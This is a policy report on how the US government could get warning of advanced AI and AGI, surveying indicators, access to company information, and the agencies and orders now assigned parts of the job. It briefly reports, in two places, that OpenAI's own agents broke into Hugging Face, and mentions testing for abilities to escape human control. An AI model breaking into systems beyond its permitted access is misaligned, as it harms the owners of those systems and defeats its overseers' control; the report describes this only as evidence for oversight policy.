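# Which US Agency Should Be Responsible for Warning of Advanced AI and AGI?

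## What would an agency responsible for AI warning have to do?

Intelligence officers use "warning" to mean a judgement that a serious development may be coming, delivered in time to someone who can act on it. Governments have mostly wanted warning of wars, terrorist attacks and new weapons. They now need warning about artificial intelligence (AI) too. The strongest systems improve from month to month, and a few private companies build most of them. Officials might learn only afterwards of an advance that shifted the balance of power or that its makers could not control.

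The job of warning about advanced AI could go to several US bodies that have little in common. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes assessments on behalf of all US intelligence agencies. It sits in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies and houses several centers for particular issues. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has an AI Security Center. The Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. The job could also go to a joint body or a new one. Choosing sensibly among these options requires a clear idea of what the work involves.

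In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), who directs work on global risks at the research organisation RAND, described a scenario to a Senate subcommittee. A leading AI company announces that its forthcoming model can supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre asked what the government would do. In this scenario the government learns about the model from the company's announcement, but an agency responsible for warning would have to know well before then.

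### The steps from sign to decision

If officials feared that a developer would soon have AI that could carry out most AI research by itself, the agency would first have to choose indicators, meaning observable signs that this was under way. It would have to choose them in advance, because almost any sign can look alarming or innocent once people are arguing about it. It would then have to collect the test scores, chip purchases, intercepted messages or company records in which the signs would appear. Its analysts would have to interpret this evidence. A lab that doubles its spending on computing, for example, may be training a much stronger model, or it may just have more customers. The analysts would also have to judge both how likely the development is and how soon it could come, because a one-in-five chance within six months calls for different action from a near certainty in ten years.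 They would then have to deliver their judgement to an official with the power to act, and confirm that the official has decided what to do, even if the decision is to do nothing.

The chain can break at any point, and *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists many past surprises in which it broke at different ones. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw the Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than the US had estimated. Many people warned of a global pandemic before COVID-19, but leaders attended to more immediate business.

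An agency can easily leave out the last step, because it can always point to the report it sent. Langan Riekhof and Lin list reasons a leader may be surprised despite a warning: the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, or the possibility did not fit the leader's agenda. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly argues that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the shocks that upended recent presidencies, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for where those forces would lead.

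*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion piece by the official who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly classified assessment for a single senior White House official. That official would be accountable for what happens next and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or brief the president on the gravest risks. With one person accountable, a failure to respond would be hard to mistake for a decision not to act.

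### Neighbouring jobs

Evaluating a model means testing what a particular system can do. Most leading developers now test their new models for abilities that could help a system escape human control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The results are useful evidence for a warning. But evaluators test only the models they are given, and the worrying model may not be among them.

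Forecasting puts probabilities and dates on future events, often with no particular reader in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that a bare 20 percent probability tells decision-makers little about whether anything they do would change the odds. They also note that forecasters have no track record on human-level AI, since it has not been achieved. A warning agency will use forecasts, but it has to connect them to a choice that someone faces now.

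An agency can give warnings without a regulator's power to make rules and punish those who break them. Companies might tell it less if it had those powers, because they have reason to be careful around anyone who can fine them. Warning also differs from emergency response, which begins when the event does. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), CAISI and other agencies published ten practices for organisations whose AI agents do something significant and unintended during testing. These would help a lab respond to an incident, but they would not help a president find out whether one is coming.

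### What counts as AGI

The development people most often have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. This definition is usable, but there are many others. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which measures AI capabilities, cites a 1997 definition from a paper on international security, which described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale with five levels. Other definitions use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent annual growth in world output.

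These definitions describe different events, which forecasters expect at very different dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour in 2116. The survey is old for this field and both dates may well be too late, but a 69-year gap between two ways of asking about human-level AI is still large. Framing the same definition differently can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

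The dispute also affects what people want done. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who expected it to give a decisive advantage to whoever got there first favoured a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's normal processes.

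"AGI is near" makes a poor warning because a reluctant official can always reply that the system is not really AGI, and no agreed measurement would settle the matter. AI abilities also develop unevenly. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system beating people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. ODNI's AI chief, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that there was no really good, consistent way to measure models across the board.

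President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), then made the official vocabulary more confusing. It directed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means an intellect beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, which is a higher bar than AGI. The order applies the name to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that existing rules, contracts and grants are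 exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

The NSA's AI Security Center was then officially renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Task Force. But the term is used inconsistently. Giella found an Energy Department announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence" science in which half of the twelve projects still had "AI" in their titles, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. A memo about "super intelligence" could concern a chatbot at the benefits office, so anyone writing a warning has to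 specify which ability is coming and what it would allow.

### Indicators, and who can see them

A roundtable at the US Capitol in September 2025 came to much the same view of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, proposes ability-based signposts: whether a system can automate research and development, work alone over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Sarma and colleagues add numerical thresholds, arguing that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is a long way off if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

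Five indicators give an idea of the range. What separates them is mostly the kind of access that each one demands.

| Indicator | Where it would show first | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in test results | Published scores, or a developer's private ones | The model itself, and test questions that its developer has never seen |
| A very large training run | Chip orders, power contracts, construction sites | Trade and energy data, satellite images, and the company's account of what the run is for |
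| AI doing AI research | Inside the developer | Internal figures, in a form that allows comparison between companies |
| A strong model that a company keeps for internal use | Inside the developer | Disclosure by the company, or a whistleblower |
| Theft of a model | The company's security logs, or the thief's networks | Prompt reports from the company, and foreign intelligence |

Test results are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they are also the most easily misread. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to measure further progress. Developers may also have seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's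 score.

Large training runs are harder to hide, and Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the more robust signals. They add that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for new abilities. An analyst who detects a giant run can therefore infer that someone is trying to develop such abilities, but needs other evidence to tell whether the attempt worked.

For sudden gains, the indicator they consider most relevant is how much AI speeds up AI research. The companies are best placed to track this, but each has reasons to keep the figures private, including concerns about competitors, regulators and its reputation. Outsiders who rely on indirect signs will do far worse, and will find it even harder to assess a model that is never released outside the company. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that a company could train and release a catastrophically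 dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers.

Theft differs from the other cases because there is no training run for anyone to notice. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and whoever copies the file has the model's abilities at once. The victim may detect the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and an intelligence service may see a new ability abroad without knowing where it came from. A warning agency would have to connect the two.

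### Abroad and at home

The agency's job would cover both foreign AI projects and American companies. *The Closing Window* asks governments to track both, and one reason it gives for tracking foreign projects is to detect when a rival approaches a dangerous threshold.

Monitoring foreign AI development looks like familiar work for intelligence agencies, whose job is to watch rivals, but it may depend less on secrets than one would expect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the news shocked Washington but not most AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Officials had assumed that a country without the best chips could not build a competitive model, while Chinese engineers were tailoring their software to get more out of the chips they had. Espionage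 would matter more for tracking a state project that published nothing.

Most frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, are American. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens by saying that the United States continues to lead the world in AI. The record of model releases supports this claim. Sarma and colleagues count four developers that released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025, each briefly taking top places on benchmarks. All four (xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) are American.

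In 1945 the US government knew how far along the American atomic bomb was because it was building it. Mitre told the senators that the government is not the developer of AI. Nor can the government easily find out what developers are doing, because the law limits what intelligence agencies may collect at home. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, says that the bodies with a mandate to oversee AI often lack the technical skill and the information, while the companies with the most telling signals have no obligation to share them and do not always have an incentive to. Even a willing company may be slow to understand its own signals. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the former official's article in the Oman Observer.

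The two kinds of work also depend on each other, so an agency that does only one will be weaker even at that one. An analyst who does not know what American labs have achieved in private, for example, will struggle to say whether a Chinese result is a major advance, a copy, or something those labs had already done.

### Three tests for a candidate

Any candidate needs technical depth, access to AI companies, and links to policymakers.

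An agency needs technical depth, meaning staff who can design their own tests, run them on the newest models and argue with a company's scientists about what the results mean. Without such staff, it would have to rely on the company's summary, which it could not dispute.

An agency has strong access if it can see unreleased models, figures on research automation and incident reports within days, and if companies cannot withdraw that access when relations worsen. An agency with weak access gets occasional voluntary briefings and otherwise relies on public information such as press releases.

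To have good links to policymakers, the agency needs, in part, a regular meeting with someone who can order action, enough standing to interrupt between meetings, and a reply afterwards that records a decision. With poor links, its report becomes one of many that policymakers receive. The agency also needs to report quickly, because Sarma and colleagues judge that annual assessments will be too slow if the largest changes come in the late 2020s. Officials and researchers need to talk often as well. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute Washington's surprise at DeepSeek to a lack of frequent contact between officials and the researchers who had a more accurate picture.

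An agency that does very well on one test cannot make up for failing another. Without technical depth it picks the wrong indicators or misreads them, without access it has no information to interpret, and without links to policymakers its warnings may be correct but change nothing. Access and links to policymakers can also conflict, because a company may be less willing to share information with an agency that is close to officials who could restrict the company.

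### What "responsible" could mean

An agency responsible for AI warning might be either the sole producer of the government's AI warnings or the lead coordinator. A sole producer has to pass all three tests by itself. A lead coordinator combines other agencies' testing and intelligence collection into a single judgement, much as the National Intelligence Officer for Warning once did for the intelligence agencies. It can rely on other agencies for technical depth and access if they have to provide them, but it needs its own links to policymakers.

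Responsibility can also mean that a particular official must answer for it if the warning never comes or has no effect. Either arrangement could include such an official. Without one, every office involved could follow its procedures correctly while the president hears nothing. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that reviews that dwell on failures of warning allow policymakers to deflect blame for their own inaction. They want reviewers to also ask why leaders did not heed the warnings they had, why no contingency plans existed, and what the inaction cost.

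## Who is responsible for watching AI progress now?

Several US offices have a written duty to watch some part of AI progress. These duties come from an act of Congress, an executive order, two presidential memoranda, a policy plan and a social media post, which differ a good deal in legal weight. A statute stands until it expires or Congress changes it, but a president can cancel a memorandum in one sentence, as President Trump did in June 2026 with the most detailed of these documents.

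### The 2024 memorandum, now cancelled

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The memorandum split the testing of frontier models among three departments.

The Commerce Department got the broadest role. Its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would be the "primary United States Government point of contact" with AI developers and would lead voluntary, unclassified safety tests of models before their release. Those tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of systems to act on their own. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much models could help with offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department also had 120 days to work towards similar tests for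 nuclear and radiological risks, and these tests could draw on secret weapons data.

Biden also required any agency that tested models for safety to share the results with the institute within 30 days. Commerce and Energy each had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year, and Energy had to say whether it recommended corrective action. These rules made up a fair part of a warning system, because they connected people who could test models to a president who could act. Their weakness was that they required reports only once a year, and the first were not due until July 2025.

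The institute had 180 days to develop or recommend ways of measuring ability in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning, a task that came close to tracking general progress. Its early tests also had to assess whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, which is similar to the indicator about AI doing AI research.

ODNI's tasks in the memorandum's section on foreign threats were defensive. It had to help revise the government's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify "foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem", and to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt. Neither task required it to assess how good Chinese models were.

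None of this is in force any more. On 5 June 2026, less than twenty months after the split began, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also treats the Biden memorandum as replaced.

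This affected the three departments differently. CAISI kept most of its work because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already given it new tasks when he restructured it in June 2025. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), CAISI is the industry's primary government contact for testing and research, runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities and national security risks, and leads evaluations of both American and adversary systems. These tasks rest on a cabinet secretary's instruction, so a later secretary could change them.

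The NSA's center has a firmer legal basis. According to Lawfare, Congress wrote it into law in the defence act for 2025, and in the following year's act told it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Writing that guidance is security work and doesn't involve judging where AI is heading.

The Department of Energy lost the most formal responsibility. The old memorandum's order to test models for nuclear risk is no longer in force, and the public text of the new one, NSPM-11, gives the department other work, mainly on computing, data sharing and partnerships with companies. The department may still continue the tests, since nothing in the public text prevents it. The requirement to send the president a yearly report on what the government's tests have found also appears to have ended, since the public text doesn't include one.

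### Who watches foreign AI

In July 2025, between the two memoranda, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a recommendation to "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. It assigns this task jointly to the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Many of the plan's items begin with "Led by" and a department's name, but this one does not. It also appears, oddly, at the end of a list about getting American industry to adopt AI.

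The item just before it does have a lead agency. The Pentagon, in coordination with ODNI, should regularly compare how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. That would show who is using AI, but not who is about to build much stronger AI.

A later part of the plan gives CAISI a larger role. It leads evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also leads work with the national security agencies on adversaries' systems, including assessments of "the state of international AI competition", which would be hard to make without judging who is ahead and by how much. The administration argues for all this testing by saying that, since America leads, its adversaries will probably soon have models with dangers similar to those of its newest ones. This is close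 to an argument for warning, because an agency that tests American models gets some notice of what is coming from abroad. The plan doesn't say who would pass that notice on, or to whom.

The plan's items are "recommended policy actions", without the force of an order, and the ones on foreign AI have no deadlines. They still count as current policy. The White House's summary of the June 2026 executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists the plan among the president's achievements.

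NSPM-11 orders the Director of National Intelligence, in coordination with the intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers chips, data centers, models, applications and government policies, wherever these threaten American security or competitiveness. This is the clearest assignment in any of the public documents, because it uses the word "shall" to give a named official a duty. But the duty is only to collect and analyze. The passage's only provision for passing on the findings requires the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing them with allies, as appropriate. The findings would presumably reach the White House, since the Director advises the president, but the memorandum sets no date or threshold at which they must. Its public text does not include the terms "warning" or "artificial general intelligence".

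Most of the memorandum is about the government's own use of AI. Trump wants soldiers and intelligence officers to get the newest models quickly, under contracts that prevent a supplier from switching them off. The Commerce Secretary is not among the memorandum's 15 addressees, and the public text mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI. So if a Chinese company released a surprisingly strong model, CAISI would lead the technical evaluation under the Action Plan, and the Director would lead the analysis under NSPM-11. Neither document explains how the two should work together.

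A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by 3 September 2026. It could contain duties the public cannot see, including a duty to warn.

### American models and Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order is the most specific current text on government access to unreleased American models. In the White House's text, it gives joint responsibility to the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their deadline was 1 August, 60 days after the signing, and they had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, the last through the head of the standards institute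 that houses CAISI.

Section 3 does not mention the Director of National Intelligence or the Energy Department. The three leads must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could include either one but are not required to.

The three leads must first develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

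The leads must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who would get early access so they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

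Under the signed order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead describes 30 days of access before release, for the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure, and adds that earlier drafts had set 90 days. If a company shares a model with partners well before its public launch, the government gets access even earlier, which is good for warning. But 30 days is the maximum, and a company could offer three. And if a company plans to keep a model for its own researchers, there is no planned release date from which to count the 30 days.

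Under the last part of section 3, none of this can be read as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can decline to take part without violating the order.

The order has two gaps as a source of warning about AI in general, only partly because access is voluntary. First, the threshold measures only cyber ability. Programming skill and hacking skill tend to rise together, so a model that made a large general advance would often cross the threshold too, but a system that was exceptional at designing pathogens or running experiments could stay below it. Second, Section 3 provides for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers, as appropriate, and mentions no other recipient. Several White House officials would hear of a designation because the NSA director has to consult them, but none of them has to receive a judgement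 about what the result means or what will probably come next.

Another part of the order could incidentally help the government track AI progress. It puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to find and confirm software flaws and get them repaired. If AI suddenly began finding many more serious flaws, that would be good evidence that models had improved, but the order treats the flaws only as things to fix.

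### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has gone further than either president in writing AGI into its instructions. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had included a new Pentagon panel in the compromise defence bill they unveiled on 7 December 2025. The bill became law on 18 December, and section 1535 gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the panel, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places the provision in the part of the act on cyberspace. Little in the provision's wording is specific to cyber operations.

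Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

Their duties include much of what a warning agency would do. They must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. These technologies include frontier models, AI agents, new chip designs and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. They must also assess where adversaries are heading with AI, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", and develop options for defending against an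 adversary's use of it. No other public text in force assigns one group to look at general AI progress both at home and abroad.

But the committee works for the Pentagon. Every listed member comes from the Defense Department, so ODNI, Commerce and Energy have no seats. The Secretary could add the NSA, which is part of the department, but the act does not require this. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed the act for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the committee's purpose as formulating Pentagon policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. The committee's forecasts are meant to inform that policy. Section 1535 gives it no technical staff of its own and no right to AI companies' internal information, and the committee's members are already among the busiest officials in Washington.

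The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its one required report is due to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The arrangement ends on 31 December 2027. Lawfare points out that the act doesn't define AGI, which leaves the definition to the members. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the committee has met. If the January report has little substance, outsiders will have reason to think the committee rarely met.

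### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest arrangement came from the White House. On 29 September 2026, leaders of AI companies went there to sign a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them that day. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media.

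According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the Force while continuing as Director of National Intelligence. The group also includes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Nobody else with a role in watching AI has such a direct formal reporting line to the president.

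The Force's mandate is much vaguer than its reporting line. Trump wrote that it would coordinate the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) calls Clayton a "czar", which suggests command, but the announcement describes coordination and outreach. The task of keeping America ahead could also make it awkward to bring the president bad news about American models.

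The choice of leaders is also odd if the Force's job is to warn. Kupor can help agencies hire technical people, and Michael knows what the Pentagon wants from AI, but none of the leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, the two departments assigned most of the testing under Biden's memorandum.

By 16 October the Force had begun work, with a 120-day deadline in February 2027, and had told AI labs to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its message to them: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This is the closest any of these bodies has come to demanding news from every leading developer. Such reports would help an analyst, since a model that behaves in unintended ways may be showing an ability its makers had not measured. But a lab could make an enormous advance without an incident, and would then have nothing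 to report. Labs may also be cautious about what they do report, because one of the Force's four leaders chairs an agency that takes companies to court.

### Overlaps and the missing duty

By December 2026 the public duties looked like this.

| Task | Who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of frontier models | CAISI | Lutnick's 2025 instructions; AI Action Plan |
| Classified tests of cyber ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA design them; the NSA director designates models | Executive Order 14409 |
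| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy until June 2026; since then CAISI leads, with help from agencies that have the expertise | NSM-25 (cancelled); AI Action Plan |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | The Director of National Intelligence; also a five-way collaboration with no lead | NSPM-11; AI Action Plan |
| Evaluating adversaries' models | CAISI, with national security agencies | Lutnick's 2025 instructions; AI Action Plan |
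| Forecasting the path to AGI | The Pentagon's steering committee, until the end of 2027 | Defence act for 2026 |
| Hearing about incidents at AI labs | The Super Intelligence Force | Its October 2026 message to the labs |
| Warning leaders about general AI progress | No one | None |

Some of the overlaps are reasonable. CAISI and the NSA can both test a model's hacking ability, since the NSA can use classified knowledge that CAISI's unclassified tests must leave out, and any disagreement between the two teams would be useful to know about. The overlap on foreign AI is harder to justify. The Director, CAISI and the Pentagon's committee all have some duty to judge how far rivals have got, but they could give a president three different answers, and none of them has the job of reconciling them.

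More agencies share the task of dealing with companies than any other. CAISI is supposed to be the companies' primary contact for testing. The June order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA negotiating a framework with the same firms. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director and the NSA's center to build security partnerships with them too, and to "coordinate and deconflict" their approaches "when practicable". The Force has added its own request for incident reports. A company with something alarming to report would have many offices to contact, and could reasonably be unsure which of them would tell the president.

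Suppose an American developer trains a model that can do most of the company's research without human help, and keeps it in-house. Executive Order 14409 would matter only if the model were also very good at hacking and the company chose to tell the government about it. CAISI could test the model if the company offered it. The Director's instruction in NSPM-11 covers foreign technology. The Pentagon's committee might discuss the model at its next quarterly meeting if a member had heard of it. The Force's request for incident reports would cover it only if something had gone wrong at the lab. Clayton would be well placed to tell the president if the news reached him, but the public documents do not make it anyone's job to find out or to tell him. Unless the classified annex to NSPM-11 fills this gap, no office has a duty to warn about AI's general progress, even though the government has assigned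 most of the work of watching it.

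## What can the government learn from inside AI companies?

An office with a duty to warn about advanced AI would need evidence on which to base its warnings. Much of the best evidence is inside a few American companies, and US intelligence agencies, which have the most experience uncovering secrets, are not allowed to collect most secrets held by Americans.

### The limits on collecting at home

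The National Security Act of 1947 gives the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", so the CIA cannot order a company to hand over its test results. The act defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or about international terrorism. Information about an American company training a model in Texas does not fit that definition. In 2004 Congress added a wider category, "national intelligence", which includes information gathered inside the country and "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". Analysts who work for the Director of National Intelligence can therefore write about American AI, but the wider definition does not give them any new power to collect information about it.

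Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the working rules for what intelligence agencies may collect about AI companies. The order protects "United States persons", and a company incorporated in the United States counts as one unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about such a company only if the information falls into one of the order's listed categories, and only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Foreign intelligence is one of the categories, but agencies other than the FBI may not seek it inside the country "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". The order came a few years after Senate investigators found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters and the NSA had read their telegrams, and any proposal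 to loosen it for AI would revive the argument over spying on Americans.

The FBI is a partial exception. It belongs to the intelligence community and also enforces the law, so it can investigate inside the United States, but only a possible crime or a foreign threat, and training a powerful model is neither. The NSA collected messages from American technology firms under Section 702, which has now lapsed, but that law allowed it to target only foreigners abroad. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so these rules do not bind it, but it has no power to demand anything from a developer.

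Reagan's order still allows agencies to collect public information, such as research papers, job advertisements and planning applications for data centers. They may use overhead photography "not directed at specific United States persons", so surveying every large data center in the country is easier to justify than closely watching one company's campus. They may sign contracts with companies. They may also collect whatever a company consents to give them, which in practice matters far more than the rest.

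Agencies can also help a company under attack. If Chinese hackers break into a lab, the lab can let the FBI and the NSA read its logs, and the agencies may then learn which model the hackers were after. But the order limits counterintelligence to threats from foreign powers, organisations and people, and from terrorists. When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, no foreign spy was involved. The FBI could have treated the break-in as a computer crime, but a criminal investigation is a slow way to learn what a model can do.

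### Voluntary access, purchases and employees

An agency that wants to know more than the public does has four realistic routes.

| Route | What it reveals | How early | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | What the company chooses to show, usually a nearly finished model | Days or weeks before release | The company or the administration |
| Government purchase | How a finished model performs on the buyer's work | Around release, or after it | The company or the buyer |
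| Compulsory reporting | Whatever the law lists | Before training starts, if the law asks for plans | Congress or a court; a president, if the duty rests on an executive order |
| Employee disclosure | What one person knows, including things the company would rather hide | Possibly months before release | The employee; the company can also deter it |

Most access so far has been voluntary. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) under President Biden intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress has passed no such regulation. CAISI's testing agreements and the early access under Executive Order 14409 both depend on the companies' consent.

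In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to settle a voluntary framework for that early access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration would not publish the terms and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. A month later the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to release the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot check whether companies have agreed to show the government anything beyond what the order describes.

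The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which companies signed at the White House on 29 September, sounds like a bigger promise. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds internal monitoring and oversight by company boards, and says federal legislation could follow.

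The accord, as these accounts describe it, gives no government agency the right to see a model, a test result or an audit, and for now the government depends on companies to share what they find voluntarily. The accord could still help indirectly, because a company that monitors its models properly will have better information to share if someone later requires it to.

Officials can learn about AI models by buying them. Staff who use a system every day will notice when a new version is much better, and a large buyer could write into its contract a right to hear about stronger models still in development. But either side can end the relationship. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. An agency that relied on purchases for its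 warnings could stop learning about a leading developer's models because of a dispute unrelated to their capabilities.

Employees of AI companies often know about advances first, but the law protects them unevenly if they tell the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It would not cover an engineer who reports only that a model now does most of the company's research, because that is not a violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who warn a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.

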